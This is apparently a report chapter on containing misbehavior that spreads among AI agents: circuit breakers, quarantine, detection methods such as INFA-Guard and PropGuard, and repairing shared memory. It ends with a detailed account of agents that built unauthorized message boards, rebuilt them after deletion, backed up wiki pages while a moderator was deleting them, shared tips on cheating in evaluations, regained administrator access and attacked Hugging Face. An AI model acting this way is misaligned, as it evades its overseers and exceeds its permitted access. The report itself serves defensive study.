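Misbehavior may also enter an agent through a shared file and leave it through a direct message. *CASPIAN* (2026) presents a detector that tracks influence across messages, memory, tools and executed actions, instead of checking each message separately.

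A breaker's signal has to change when the agents' behavior changes. Shaikh and colleagues describe a detector meant to stop stalled repairs. For one class of failures, it compared only the name of the failed check, which stayed the same however many defects the agent had fixed, so it flagged every such repair as stalled in the third round. In one case, the agent had progressed from a crash to five failing tests and then to two when the detector stopped it. That run fell from six working components to three. The researchers found two more detectors with the same flaw by replaying recorded failures, a test that operators can run before a breaker goes live.

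### How many alarms would be false

Outbreaks are probably rare compared with ordinary work, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose agents add 100 entries to a shared record every 10 minutes, and a reviewer wrongly rejects 2 percent of honest entries. That averages two wrong rejections every 10 minutes. Suppose also that one real outbreak occurs every 10 days and always trips the breaker. The table shows how the threshold affects false alarms if the reviewer's mistakes are independent.

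| Rejections in 10 minutes that trip the breaker | False trips in 10 days | Share of trips that are false | Cheats needed to trip it, in addition to two wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 | 99% | 3 |
| 6 | 22 | 96% | 4 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 57% | 6 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 5% | 8 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 removes nearly all the false trips, but five more cheats enter the record before the breaker opens. The higher threshold also misses slower outbreaks. If agents add only three cheats every 10 minutes, the breaker trips in fewer than 1 percent of those periods. A second count over two hours would catch this outbreak, because rejections would rise from about 24 to about 60.

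The table is probably too optimistic, because a reviewer's mistakes tend to come in clusters. On the platform that Shaikh and colleagues studied, one check rejected the same coding pattern 16 times across four services, even though the pattern came from a software framework's own documentation. If many agents start using such a pattern at once, their honest work could trip the breaker even at a threshold of 10. A person should therefore look at several of the rejected entries soon after each time the breaker trips.

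### One agent, one group or everyone

The breaker in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit blocks only a single agent in a single session. This suits one agent stuck in a loop, but it can miss agents copying a cheat from each other. If 12 agents each post one cheat to a shared record within 10 minutes, each agent's count is only one, but the count for the whole record is 12. To catch copying, a breaker has to add up signals across agents, even if it then stops only some of them.

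Once the breaker trips, it can cut off the groups that posted the rejected work and leave the tool open to the rest. If cheats come from many groups, or the gateway can't identify who wrote them, it is safer to stop everyone. But a fleet-wide cutoff lets one faulty agent shut down the tool for everyone by posting 10 bad entries. The breaker can prevent this by counting the different agents with rejected work instead of counting rejections. This requires the gateway to verify identities, as rate limits do.

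A breaker can also block the agents that depend on a failed agent's output. *Recursive Governance* (2026) simulates this with a mathematical model of 17 agents. When one agent failed, the model blocked six that depended on it directly or through an intermediary. It labeled direct dependents separately from more distant ones, so responders would know which to check first. An agent's place in the workflow determines whether the model blocks it, so in a real fleet some of those six might never have adopted the behavior. Doing the same for a shared record means finding the agents that opened the harmful entries, so the gateway has to log reads as well as writes.

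### Why stopping writes is not enough

A gateway can block agents from writing to a record, reading it, or both. Suppose the record contains five cheats when the breaker trips, and 60 agents on the same task haven't opened it yet. If the breaker blocks only writes, all 60 can still read the cheats. At the 34 percent rate Vaid measured for rejected cheats, about 20 more agents will cheat. They can't add their own cheats to the record, so the cheating won't spread further through it, but they may still pass the behavior on through messages or files. Blocking reads as well would prevent all 20 cases.

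Stopping all reads also hides honest work and useful warnings. A better long-term solution is to hide only the suspicious entries. The breaker could close the whole record for a few minutes while a reviewer finds the rejected entries, other entries that use the same method, and later entries by agents that had read them.

Repairing a shared record is easier if it keeps its history. In *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, Henderson and Nagpal recommend append-only storage that records the origin of each entry and lets operators restore an earlier version. They warn that corrupted memory can keep causing failures even after someone removes the original source. Append-only storage also keeps harmful entries, so the gateway has to hide them from agents while leaving them available to investigators.

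Restoring an earlier version of the whole record is quicker, but it removes the legitimate entries that agents have added since. Undoing one agent's work is also difficult if other agents have built on it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists coordinating such reversals among its unsolved problems, along with irreversible actions such as sending an email.

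Old entries can do harm even if nobody misbehaved. On the platform that Shaikh and colleagues studied, one service's event log lay outside the workspace that the system cleaned between runs, so it collected 21 events over six runs. A test that expected exactly one event then found three and failed, although the service worked correctly. Repairing the code could not fix this, because the cause was in the log. After an outbreak, an operator should check logs and temporary files that the normal cleanup doesn't reach.

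Cached copies can also keep harmful material available. Velida, in *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents*, describes a health-data assistant whose tools save successful results for five minutes or an hour, depending on the date of the data, so it can answer some questions while the data service is down. If a saved entry were harmful, agents could still read it for up to an hour after the breaker opened, so the breaker has to clear or block the cache as well. Neither step removes what agents have already read into their conversations or memory files, so those agents need a separate check.

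### Refusing calls or using another tool

When the breaker is open, the system can refuse the work (fail closed) or fall back to another method. For ordinary outages, Fowler suggests fallbacks such as queuing a card payment or showing slightly old data. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), a proposed design for checking what AI systems do, makes the choice depend on risk. If its safety check takes too long, the system blocks high-risk actions and opens a case for investigation. It may let lower-risk actions go ahead if it logs them and alerts someone. Repeated time-outs trip a breaker that puts the whole system into a reduced mode.

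When a breaker trips on misbehavior, failing closed is the better default for anything other agents will read. Data from before the first harmful entry can be a good fallback. A second tool is a good fallback only if it has the same checks as the first. Zealynx, a security firm, lists fallback paths that bypass a policy among the most common ways agent failures spread. For example, if the breaker blocks a reviewed code record and agents switch to an unreviewed shared folder, they can exchange the same cheats with less oversight.

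Agents may also find a substitute that the operator never chose. A coding agent that can't save to the record may put its work in a temporary folder or send it directly to teammates, just to finish its task. The same risk arises when an operator removes a tool, as OpenAI did with the package service that its agents had used as a message board. The breaker's refusal should therefore include an instruction to wait, continue without the tool or end the task, along with an instruction not to look for a substitute.

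Even an approved substitute can fail if too many agents switch to it at once. Suppose two search services each receive 60 calls a minute and can handle 100. If a breaker cuts off the first and all its users move to the second, the second receives 120. At least 20 calls a minute fail, and agents that repeat them add to the load. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes an overloaded service that loses memory for saved results, so it passes more requests to the service behind it, which then runs out of computing power. Limiting calls to the substitute and increasing the delay between retries reduce this risk.

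Retries cost more with agents than with ordinary programs because each one may send the whole conversation to the model again. Velida estimates that, in a hypothetical failure of one data service, his assistant could make 50 tool calls at a cost of about $2, and that a breaker would reduce this to three calls and about one cent. These estimates assume that the agent accepts the breaker's refusal and reports it to the user.

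### A trial that lets the behavior back in

The standard half-open test checks whether the tool works. The tool keeps working during an outbreak, so the trial calls succeed and the breaker closes while agents are still cheating. If the misbehavior trips the breaker again, it can open and close repeatedly, and agents add more cheats to the record each time it closes.

The trial should therefore test the agents' work. The gateway could accept a small number of new entries, keep them hidden from other agents, and send them to a reviewer. If 10 percent of entries are still cheats, there is a 73 percent chance (0.9³) that three in a row are honest, so three clean entries would show very little. At that rate, a reviewer who recognizes every cheat needs to check 29 entries to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The trial should also include the task that set off the outbreak, since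 agents may behave well on everything else.

Work that waited during the cutoff needs the same review. Three Dots Labs' *Circuit Breaker* explains that messages can pile up in a queue while a breaker is open and are processed once it closes. If a breaker stays open for two hours on a record that normally receives 100 entries every 10 minutes, 1,200 entries may be waiting. If 5 percent of them are cheats, closing the breaker would release 60 cheats at once, far more than it took to trip it.

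Microsoft's toolkit has an operator reset the breaker instead of running automatic trials. The reset also clears the agent's recent call history, so if the agent is still misbehaving, the breaker won't react until its score is high again. The operator should therefore fix the cause before the reset. If a broken test led many agents to cheat independently and hasn't been fixed, the cheating will return as soon as the record reopens, even if the operator has hidden every old cheat.

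### OWASP's guidance and the evidence for breakers

OWASP, an organization known for its lists of software security risks, includes cascading failures in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. More than 100 experts contributed to the list, which OWASP (2025) published in December. The entry on cascading failures contains ten guidelines, which Velida quotes and applies to his assistant. The ones closest to circuit breakers are:

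- Put circuit breakers, quotas and caps on progress between the agent that plans work and the agent that carries it out.
- Detect commands that spread quickly, and slow or pause activity when something unusual happens.
- Check high-risk output, with a person or another agent, before it travels further.
- Replay the last week's agent actions in an isolated copy of the system before giving agents more freedom, and go ahead only if the possible damage stays within set limits.
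- Keep tamper-evident logs that show where each action came from.

These guidelines identify where to put a breaker but don't set thresholds or specify when to reopen it. An earlier draft of the entry, by Henderson and Nagpal, uses the term more broadly. It recommends automatic checks whenever work passes to another agent or to a tool, with a failed check stopping that piece of work. These checks are more like a filter than a three-state switch, because they judge each output separately and don't cut off the tool after repeated problems. The two can be combined, with the filter's rejections tripping the switch.

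The draft also recommends injecting faults before deployment to see how they spread. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that teams often build recovery measures for each component but never test them together, and then discover failures that cross components only during real incidents. For a breaker on a shared record, a useful test would plant a known cheat in it and measure how many agents read the cheat before the cutoff, how many adopt it afterward, and where they send their work while the record is closed.

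No published experiment appears to have measured how well a circuit breaker contains misbehavior that agents copy from one another. Paul and Nandy (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Compound AI System Reliability*. They tested breakers against technical faults in a system of six components, including a document search, a language model and a set of tools. They designed 23 faults, such as a slow tool or a search index that no longer matched its queries, and ran each 100 times with and without the breaker. The breaker opened after 5 failures in 30 seconds and stayed open for 30 seconds. It reduced the average number of components that a fault reached by 89 percent, from 3.8 to 0.4.

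This shows that a breaker can stop a fault from passing down a chain when the system can recognize the fault. Recognizing misbehavior is the harder part, and Paul and Nandy found that even ordinary faults are hard to recognize. In 51 percent of the 150 incidents they analyzed, the system kept producing wrong output that passed all health checks. Teams took 4.2 days on average to discover these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Paul and Nandy therefore recommend that breakers monitor the quality of output, such as the relevance of search results, as well as errors. Their 89 percent is an average over many kinds of fault, so it doesn't show how well the breaker worked against silent ones. In a separate test, quality checks between components caught 73 percent of silent failures. Unlike faulty components, agents can also learn from one another and look for another route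 when a breaker opens, so the reduction for copied misbehavior could be much smaller.

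## Quarantining suspected agents and letting them back

A circuit breaker blocks a tool, but an affected agent can still spread misbehavior through its other channels, so quarantine cuts off the whole agent. The operator has to detect the agent, decide which others to isolate with it, cut their channels, then clean the agents and reconnect them. Each step depends on the others, so even a fast cut achieves little if the agent returns with the same harmful memory file.

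*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting the state of agents, separates raising an alarm about an agent from deciding what to do with it. A monitoring program that suspects an agent marks it as under review and gives a short reason code. A coordinator compares this alarm with those from other monitors and with what the agent is currently doing. It then either quarantines the agent, moves it to a restricted environment or returns it to normal. Once the coordinator orders a quarantine, other software stops sending the agent tasks, and the operator can revoke its credentials. The alarm never includes the suspicious text, which is sensible because quoting a cheat in an alarm would expose every agent that read the alarm to the cheat.

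### Telling the seed from the agents it affected

In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a graph neural network to find attackers in teams of agents. The network scores each agent using its own messages and those of the agents linked to it. After every round of discussion, G-Safeguard flags the agents that look like attackers and removes their outgoing links, so they still receive messages but nobody receives their replies. *Before Agents Speak* (2026) either makes the same kind of cut to the one agent it rates most likely to spread errors or gives that agent new instructions to check others' work cautiously.

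Cutting off the attacker doesn't stop the agents it has already persuaded. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting attackers spread misbehavior for one round and then neutralizing only the attackers. Two rounds later, the share of misbehaving agents was 30 percent higher in attacks through tools, and 11 percent higher in attacks through memory, than when the researchers also treated the persuaded agents.

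Their method, INFA-Guard, therefore looks for both. In this report's terms, the attacker is the seed and the persuaded agents are the other affected agents. After each round, the method works as follows:

1. It turns each agent's replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It records the latest reply, the change since the previous one and the average so far. The change matters because a persuaded agent starts out answering correctly and switches later.
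2. A graph neural network combines these numbers with the messages between agents. It gives each agent one score for being an attacker and another for being affected.
3. The method then checks the scores against the network, since misbehavior must have reached an affected agent from a neighbor. If an agent flagged as affected has no flagged neighbor, is more than two links from any known attacker and has a steady score, the method clears it. If the agent is closer or its score is rising, the method also flags its most suspicious neighbor.
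4. It replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like one, including that agent's model, role, memory and tools. Affected agents stay in place, but another AI model rewrites their replies to remove harmful content.

The links stay in place, so honest agents can still check one another. But the third step works only if the operator knows every channel. An agent that picked up a cheat through an unplanned channel, or started cheating because of a broken task, may have no affected neighbor, so INFA-Guard could clear it by mistake or flag an innocent neighbor. If the fourth step copies an agent that is affected but undetected, the replacement inherits the harmful memory.

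### How well cutting and replacing work

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with a third, which traces misbehavior back to its source and repairs it there. The table shows the share of misbehaving agents in the *PropGuard* tests and in those of Zhou and colleagues. All the agent teams were randomly linked and ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| Attack | Tests by | No defense | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
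|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to common-sense questions | Zhou and colleagues | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% | – |
| Wrong answers to common-sense questions | Yan and colleagues | 44.7% | 27.3% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Harmful instructions through tools | Zhou and colleagues | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% | – |
| Harmful instructions through tools | Yan and colleagues | 48.3% | 25.3% | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| False information in memory | Zhou and colleagues | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% | – |
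| False information in memory | Yan and colleagues | 45.7% | 18.3% | 12.3% | 7.7% |

Each new method did best in its own developers' tests, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that all three help. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Zhou and colleagues applied the defense after every round, while Yan and colleagues apparently let misbehavior spread for three rounds first. INFA-Guard also didn't perform best in every comparison in its own paper. When the agents ran on the larger Qwen3-235B model, 3.7 percent misbehaved in tool attacks under INFA-Guard, compared with 0.3 percent under AgentSafe, which limits the data agents can access.

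The figures for wrong answers include ordinary mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that 29 percent of GPT-4o-mini agents in star-shaped teams answered common-sense questions wrongly before any discussion. After three rounds, the share had risen to 49 percent without a defense and was still 29 percent with G-Safeguard. Cutting communication had prevented wrong answers from spreading but could not correct the original errors.

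Both methods also worked in larger networks without retraining. G-Safeguard, trained on teams of eight, reduced the share of misbehaving agents from 23 to 2 percent in a network of 80 agents and from 51 to 12 percent in a network of 65. INFA-Guard reduced it from 17 to 9 percent in a network of 50. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) tested G-Safeguard in a recommendation system whose agents represent users and items, and found less contamination among the user agents in every case.

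Cutting links can also do harm. When Claude 3.5 Haiku agents faced tool attacks, more of them misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes. In the star network, the share rose from 17 to 25 percent. This may be because G-Safeguard cut off honest agents whose messages were helping the others resist.

These experiments also differ from a fleet where cheating spreads. The attackers promoted wrong answers or harmful actions from the start, and both detectors learned from labeled examples of such attacks. An agent that copies one cheat but does the rest of its work honestly may be much harder to detect.

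### How quickly the cut has to come

Any detector that relies on messages acts only after some agents have been exposed. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) studied how quickly a quarantine must act to contain a worm. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines, in which each infected machine tried 10 random addresses per second. One defense blocked each infected machine a fixed time after its infection, and another blocked all traffic that matched the worm's code.

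Blocking machines kept the outbreak below 1 percent of the vulnerable machines for a day only if it took less than 20 minutes. This limit follows from the worm's speed. At 10 attempts a second, each with a 1 in 11,930 chance of success, an infected machine needed about 20 minutes to infect another. A faster block stopped it before it had infected one other machine on average, which kept R below 1. The same calculation works for agents:

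time available = 1 ÷ (new exposures per hour × adoption rate)

If an agent causes 20 new exposures an hour and one in ten leads to adoption, responders have 30 minutes to detect the problem, decide what to do and cut the agent off before it spreads the behavior to an average of one other agent. If 94 percent of exposures lead to adoption, as with the accepted cheats in Vaid's experiment, they have only about 3 minutes. That is too short for most human responders, so the first cut has to be automatic. Limiting messages gives responders more time. At 4 exposures an hour and 10 percent adoption, they have two and a half hours.

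An operator should also plan for outbreaks that spread further than average. After four hours without any defense, Moore and colleagues' worm had infected 55 percent of vulnerable machines on average, but a planner had to allow for 80 percent to be 95 percent sure of covering the outcome.

Blocking the worm's code allowed much more time, up to 2 hours, because one description of the code was enough to stop every copy. For a worm ten times as fast, the defense had to react within 18 minutes to keep infections to 10 percent, compared with 3 minutes for blocking machines. This advantage only partly carries over to agents. Moore and colleagues point out that if a worm changed its code on every machine, each version might need its own description, and the advantage would disappear. Copied cheats often vary this way, so a filter for agents has to compare meaning instead. Xie and colleagues built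 a filter that does this for factual claims. In at least 89 percent of runs, it kept a planted error from taking hold by the end of the run.

Coverage mattered as much as speed. Moore and colleagues simulated filters at the 100 largest internet providers, which together covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks. A worm making 100 attempts a second still reached at least 18 percent of vulnerable machines, even when the filters reacted in under a second, because some of its many attempts went through the few open paths. Agents send far fewer messages, so an unfiltered channel that they rarely use matters less. An unfiltered shared folder that they use every day could matter much more, because much of their work passes through it. Unlike internet providers, the operator of a fleet can use a single gateway to cut an agent off from all its planned channels at once.

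### The cost of false alarms

Suppose 10 agents in a fleet of 1,000 are affected, and a detector flags 90 percent of them and 5 percent of the healthy agents.

| | Affected agents | Healthy agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and cut off | 9 | about 50 |
| Left connected | 1 | about 940 |

Only about 15 percent of the quarantined agents are affected, even though the detector seems good. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. Wang and colleagues report that G-Safeguard's accuracy was above 75 percent in most of their memory-attack tests, but in this fleet a detector that never flagged any agent would be 99 percent accurate, because only 1 percent of the agents are affected. An operator therefore needs to know the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

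If every flagged agent waits eight hours for a person to inspect it, the healthy ones lose about 400 hours of work in total. A ten-minute quarantine reduces this to about 8 hours. But if nobody checks the agents during those ten minutes, the nine affected agents among them are released too.

An automatic second test can keep the quarantine short for most healthy agents. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 8 of the 9 affected agents and 2 or 3 of the 50 healthy ones stay in quarantine. A person then has to inspect about 11 agents instead of 59. However, about two affected agents go free instead of one. The second test should examine different evidence, such as changed files if the first examined messages, because two similar tests are likely to make the same mistakes.

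The operator also has to repeat the search. At the growth rate in the earlier example with an R of 4, one missed agent would become 10 affected agents again in about an hour and a half.

### Short quarantines that end automatically

Some designs are meant to work even when the detector is often wrong. *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2003) proposes cutting off each machine as soon as it looks suspicious and releasing it after a short time, even if nobody has inspected it. If the machine still looks suspicious, the system cuts it off again.

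They tested the idea with a mathematical model and simulations of a worm like Slammer among 75,000 machines. The detector took 5 seconds on average to flag an infected machine and raised about two false alarms a day for each healthy one. Each quarantine lasted 10 seconds, so a healthy machine lost only about 20 seconds a day. An infected machine alternated between about 5 seconds of freedom and 10 seconds of quarantine, which meant that about two thirds of infected machines were cut off at any moment. In general, if an agent or machine gets flagged λ times an hour while free and each quarantine lasts T hours, the share cut off is:

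share cut off = λT ÷ (1 + λT)

These quarantines cut the worm's growth rate to about a third but didn't stop it, because infected machines kept returning to the network. Stopping the worm also required cleaning them. At the simulated worm's speed, an infected machine infected about 0.35 others in each 5-second period outside quarantine. If the operator cleaned every machine during its first or second quarantine, each would infect at most 0.7 others on average. Waiting until the third quarantine would raise that average to just above 1, enough for the worm to keep spreading.

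The next table applies the formula to the detector in the agent example, which at each check catches 90 percent of affected agents and flags 5 percent of healthy ones. The table assumes hourly checks and no cleaning.

| Length of quarantine | Affected agents cut off at any time | Healthy agents cut off at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 13% | 0.8% |
| 2 hours | 64% | 9% |
| 8 hours | 88% | 29% |

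This operator would have to quarantine 9 percent of healthy agents to cut off about two thirds of affected ones, the same share of infected machines that Zou and colleagues cut off. Checking every 5 minutes and holding agents for 10 minutes gives the same percentages, because they depend on the length of the quarantine relative to the time between checks. Short quarantines isolated so few healthy machines in the worm simulation because the detector flagged an infected machine about 8,600 times as often as a healthy one. In the agent example, the detector flags an affected agent only 18 times as often as a healthy one.

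So quarantining agents requires either a much better detector or a useful check during each quarantine. The length of the quarantine also has to suit the agents' pace, as a 10-second cut would hardly affect an agent that takes several minutes over one step. Where the detector could tell which type of connection looked suspicious, Zou and colleagues blocked only that type. This part of the design carries over well to agents, since an operator could stop a suspected agent from writing to the shared record while letting it continue its own task, provided that the task can't do harm.

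### Cutting suspects, their contacts or everyone

Once inspection confirms that an agent is affected, the operator must decide what to do about the agents that read its output. Suppose inspection confirms eight affected agents and six others have read each one's work, for a total of 48 contacts. At the 44 percent rate from Vaid's large networks, about 21 contacts would be affected, a much higher share than the 15 percent among the agents that the detector flagged. Cutting off the contacts would then clearly be justified. If only 1 percent of exposures led to adoption, nearly all 48 would be healthy, and it would make more sense to leave them connected and watch them closely.

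A short pause of the whole fleet can lose less work than a long quarantine of suspects. Stopping all 1,000 agents for ten minutes loses about 167 hours of work, while holding 50 healthy suspects for eight hours loses 400. The pause also stops any misbehaving agent that the detector missed. It is the better choice when agents adopt the misbehavior so fast that only a few minutes are available, when the logs don't show who read what, or when misbehavior appears in many groups at once. But the pause only provides time to find and fix the cause.

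### Why restarting an agent may not be enough

Restarting an agent usually clears its conversation, which was the main way that cheating carried over to a new problem in Vaid's experiments. But the misbehavior can survive elsewhere. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, notes that an attack can have long-lasting effects once it reaches an agent's memory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a controlled attack in which a single message caused a lasting infection that spread through several agents in an unmodified framework.

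Unfinished work may be the greatest danger, because a fresh agent that takes over a quarantined agent's task may simply carry out the harmful step, as agents often did in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. Stored files can also pass the misbehavior to agents that start later. A thorough cleaning therefore covers several places:

| Where misbehavior can survive | What the operator can do |
|---|---|
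| Running conversation | Start a new one |
| Memory files | Restore a version from before the first exposure |
| Unfinished task | Cancel pending steps and restart from the original instructions |
| Files and shared records | Hide or repair what the agent wrote after the exposure |
| Helper agents and scheduled jobs | Quarantine and check them as well |

To restore the right version, the operator needs to know when the exposure happened. PropGuard, Yan and colleagues' method, reconstructs this from a record of each agent's messages, memory, tool results and replies in every round. An AI model trained for the task starts from the most suspicious points and follows the connections between them. Another model judges which points are harmful and whether the cause was a message, a tool result, a memory entry or the agent's own reasoning. A harmful point is a source if no earlier harmful point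 leads to it. PropGuard repairs the sources, for example by cleaning a memory entry or rerunning a tool, and then has the downstream agents redo their work in order.

This repair preserved more useful work than cutting links. When Yan and colleagues replaced it with simple cuts, the agent team still got the right result in 85 percent of memory-attack tasks, down from 93 percent. In tool attacks, most agents resisted in 87 percent of cases, down from 97 percent. But the method can only redo work inside the system, so it can't take back an email or a payment.

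### Tests before release

Computer networks offer a precedent for release tests. *Internet Quarantines* (Schneier, 2010) describes products that let a computer join a private network only if its security updates are current and its antivirus software finds it clean. Computers that fail are sometimes put on a separate network with limited functions. For agents, the equivalent is a restricted environment where they can work, but a reviewer checks their output before anyone else reads it.

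The test should include problems like the one that set off the misbehavior, and the operator should compare the results with those of agents that were never exposed. Even those agents sometimes cheat, so requiring perfect behavior could keep some agents in quarantine forever.

Suppose an agent that is still affected cheats on 70 percent of such problems and a healthy one on 32 percent, the rates from Vaid's test of a second problem. The operator gives each agent 20 problems, starting each time from the same saved state, and releases those that cheat on 10 or fewer. This would wrongly release about 5 percent of the affected agents and wrongly hold about 3 percent of the healthy ones. Giving each agent only five problems and releasing those that cheat on two or fewer would raise these errors to about 16 and 19 percent. A healthy rate of 32 percent would still be far too high for normal work,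 but the operator would need to repair the task or change the model to lower it, since a longer quarantine wouldn't help.

A released agent can also pick up the behavior again. In the model that Wu and colleagues use, an agent whose session has been reset is as vulnerable as it was before. The operator should therefore remove the source of the misbehavior before releasing any agent, and add a warning about the misbehavior to each agent's standing instructions. Such warnings worked well in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

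## What happens when agents replace a channel that was cut

Closing a channel contains misbehavior only as long as the agents don't open another one. In July 2026, OpenAI erased a message board that its agents had built without permission, and other agents soon built a new one in the same service. This is probably the most detailed record so far of agents replacing a lost channel, though it didn't come from a designed experiment.

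### Notes in a package service

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often have no internet access. To let agents install software, it connected many sandboxes to Artifactory, an internal package service. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first message on Artifactory to May 12, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. The agent reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it left a note asking for it. From May 13, other agents found notes like this and added their own.

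The agents could start the board without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them a shared login for installing packages that also let them write files others could read. Channels like this can begin without any attempt to communicate. OpenAI explains in its summary of the incident that an agent often saved a file as a memory aid for itself. Other agents that found the file then realized they could use the service to work together.

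OpenAI's staff saw signs of the agents' message board weeks before anyone cut it. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using it. On June 27, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Heavy agent traffic continued for another week and brought the package service down late on July 4.

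On July 5, responders found that somebody had gained administrator access to the service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6, a rebuilt version was running that no longer gave new work the shared login and blocked the route to administrator access. The rebuild also erased the message board, which OpenAI calls a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or its significance, so they had no reason to check whether agents could start another.

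### A new board within a day

Evaluations resumed on July 7. The largest runs used ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into a program through one specified flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

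The first agents in these transcripts started at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. About three hours later, agents had regained internet access through the package service. OpenAI dates the first entry on the new message board to 16:01 on July 8, 19 hours after the start. According to METR, the agent that founded the main board spent about seven hours testing whether its ability to write there could help with its task. It then concluded that the task was impossible and, at about 23:00, posted a request for help.

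By that time, other agents had been exchanging messages elsewhere in the same service for about five hours. The founder of the main board didn't know about them, so agents independently invented a message board at least twice that day. An operator who found and closed one board would have left the other open.

OpenAI's repairs made it harder for agents to become administrators but did not stop them from leaving messages. METR found that the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough to leave messages. An operator can therefore close every known security hole in a service and still leave a channel open, because the channel may use only functions the agents need for their work.

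Three hours after the first message on the new board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. The number of agents doubled about every half hour at first, but rose by less than half between the third and sixth hours. By then, the board had probably reached most of the running agents that were likely to find it. Many more joined when OpenAI launched new groups of agents on July 10 and 11.

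By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers had reached parts of its production systems and copied private data. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on one internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

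That research model had been in training while the earlier board existed, which may help explain why its agents built another so soon. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behavior grew out of training agents to collaborate with an approved tool, and erasing the board did not change what the model had learned.

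### Erasing messages and stopping agents

A second group of OpenAI agents replaced messages while someone was still deleting them. They had taken over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to Fortune (2026), the agents used the wiki to share tips on cheating in evaluations. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the Nightingale Collective, a group of researchers, found roughly 17,000 posts there.

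On June 19, agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. According to Simon Willison's timeline, they made backup copies under names late in the alphabet, and one posted a notice telling readers where to look if a page vanished. Three days later, activity fell to zero, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down. It resumed only briefly, on another topic, on July 1 and 2.

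Similarly, many of the agents on the message board stopped at once during the attack on Hugging Face, at about 01:30 on July 12. METR could not determine why. By early that morning, all eleven agents it identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Activity dropped significantly, although the board remained open.

In both cases, activity fell after agents stopped running, whereas when their messages were deleted, other agents rebuilt or copied those messages. Stopping agents therefore seems more reliable than deleting messages, but activity in the Hugging Face attack may also have fallen for other reasons. The agents were failing to find what they were looking for, and on July 13 the company shut out those that remained.

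Stopping the agents also doesn't remove what they stored. After July 13, a later group found the package-service board and adopted some of its conventions. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model recovered material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access. An operator who stops a group of agents therefore has to clear their messages and files before starting the next group.

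### The measures of July 20 and after

OpenAI did not detect the renewed activity until July 19, when a security tool flagged unusual use of accounts connected to the package service. OpenAI staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

| Date | Measure | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| July 19–20 | Stopped ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones | The active agents and the tasks that had set them off |
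| July 20 | Disabled 311 repositories, or storage areas, that agents had used for messages | The known message boards |
| July 20 | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | The agents' control of the service |
| July 20 | Blocked the sandboxes' access to the package service, which OpenAI later removed from them completely | The service that had hosted the boards |
| July 20 | Denied all outbound network access at first, and required stronger sandboxes | Other paths out of the sandboxes, including unknown ones |
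| By July 23 | Shut down all work using the family of research models and locked away the models' files | The agents most likely to build another board |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and use of the main model in the attack and of models derived from it | Further use of that model |
| July 29 | Found and shut down one more version from the same family | A version that the earlier shutdown had missed |

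OpenAI took these measures together, so nobody can tell which were necessary. Denying network access might have been enough, or the agents might have found a way around it if OpenAI had not shut down the research models three days later.

The failure in early July is easier to interpret. OpenAI also combined several measures then, including removing the shared login from new work and restricting what agents could request, but agents built another board. That combination was therefore not enough for these agents and tasks. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents, so the speed of the replacement may not be typical, and a different model might not have tried to replace the board at all.

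OpenAI also changed how it handles alarms after the incident. In June, its staff had identified the message board and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alarm to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also monitors agents' written reasoning more widely, and says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is based on a known incident, so it is weaker evidence than a test on new behavior would be.

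### Impossible tasks and shared methods

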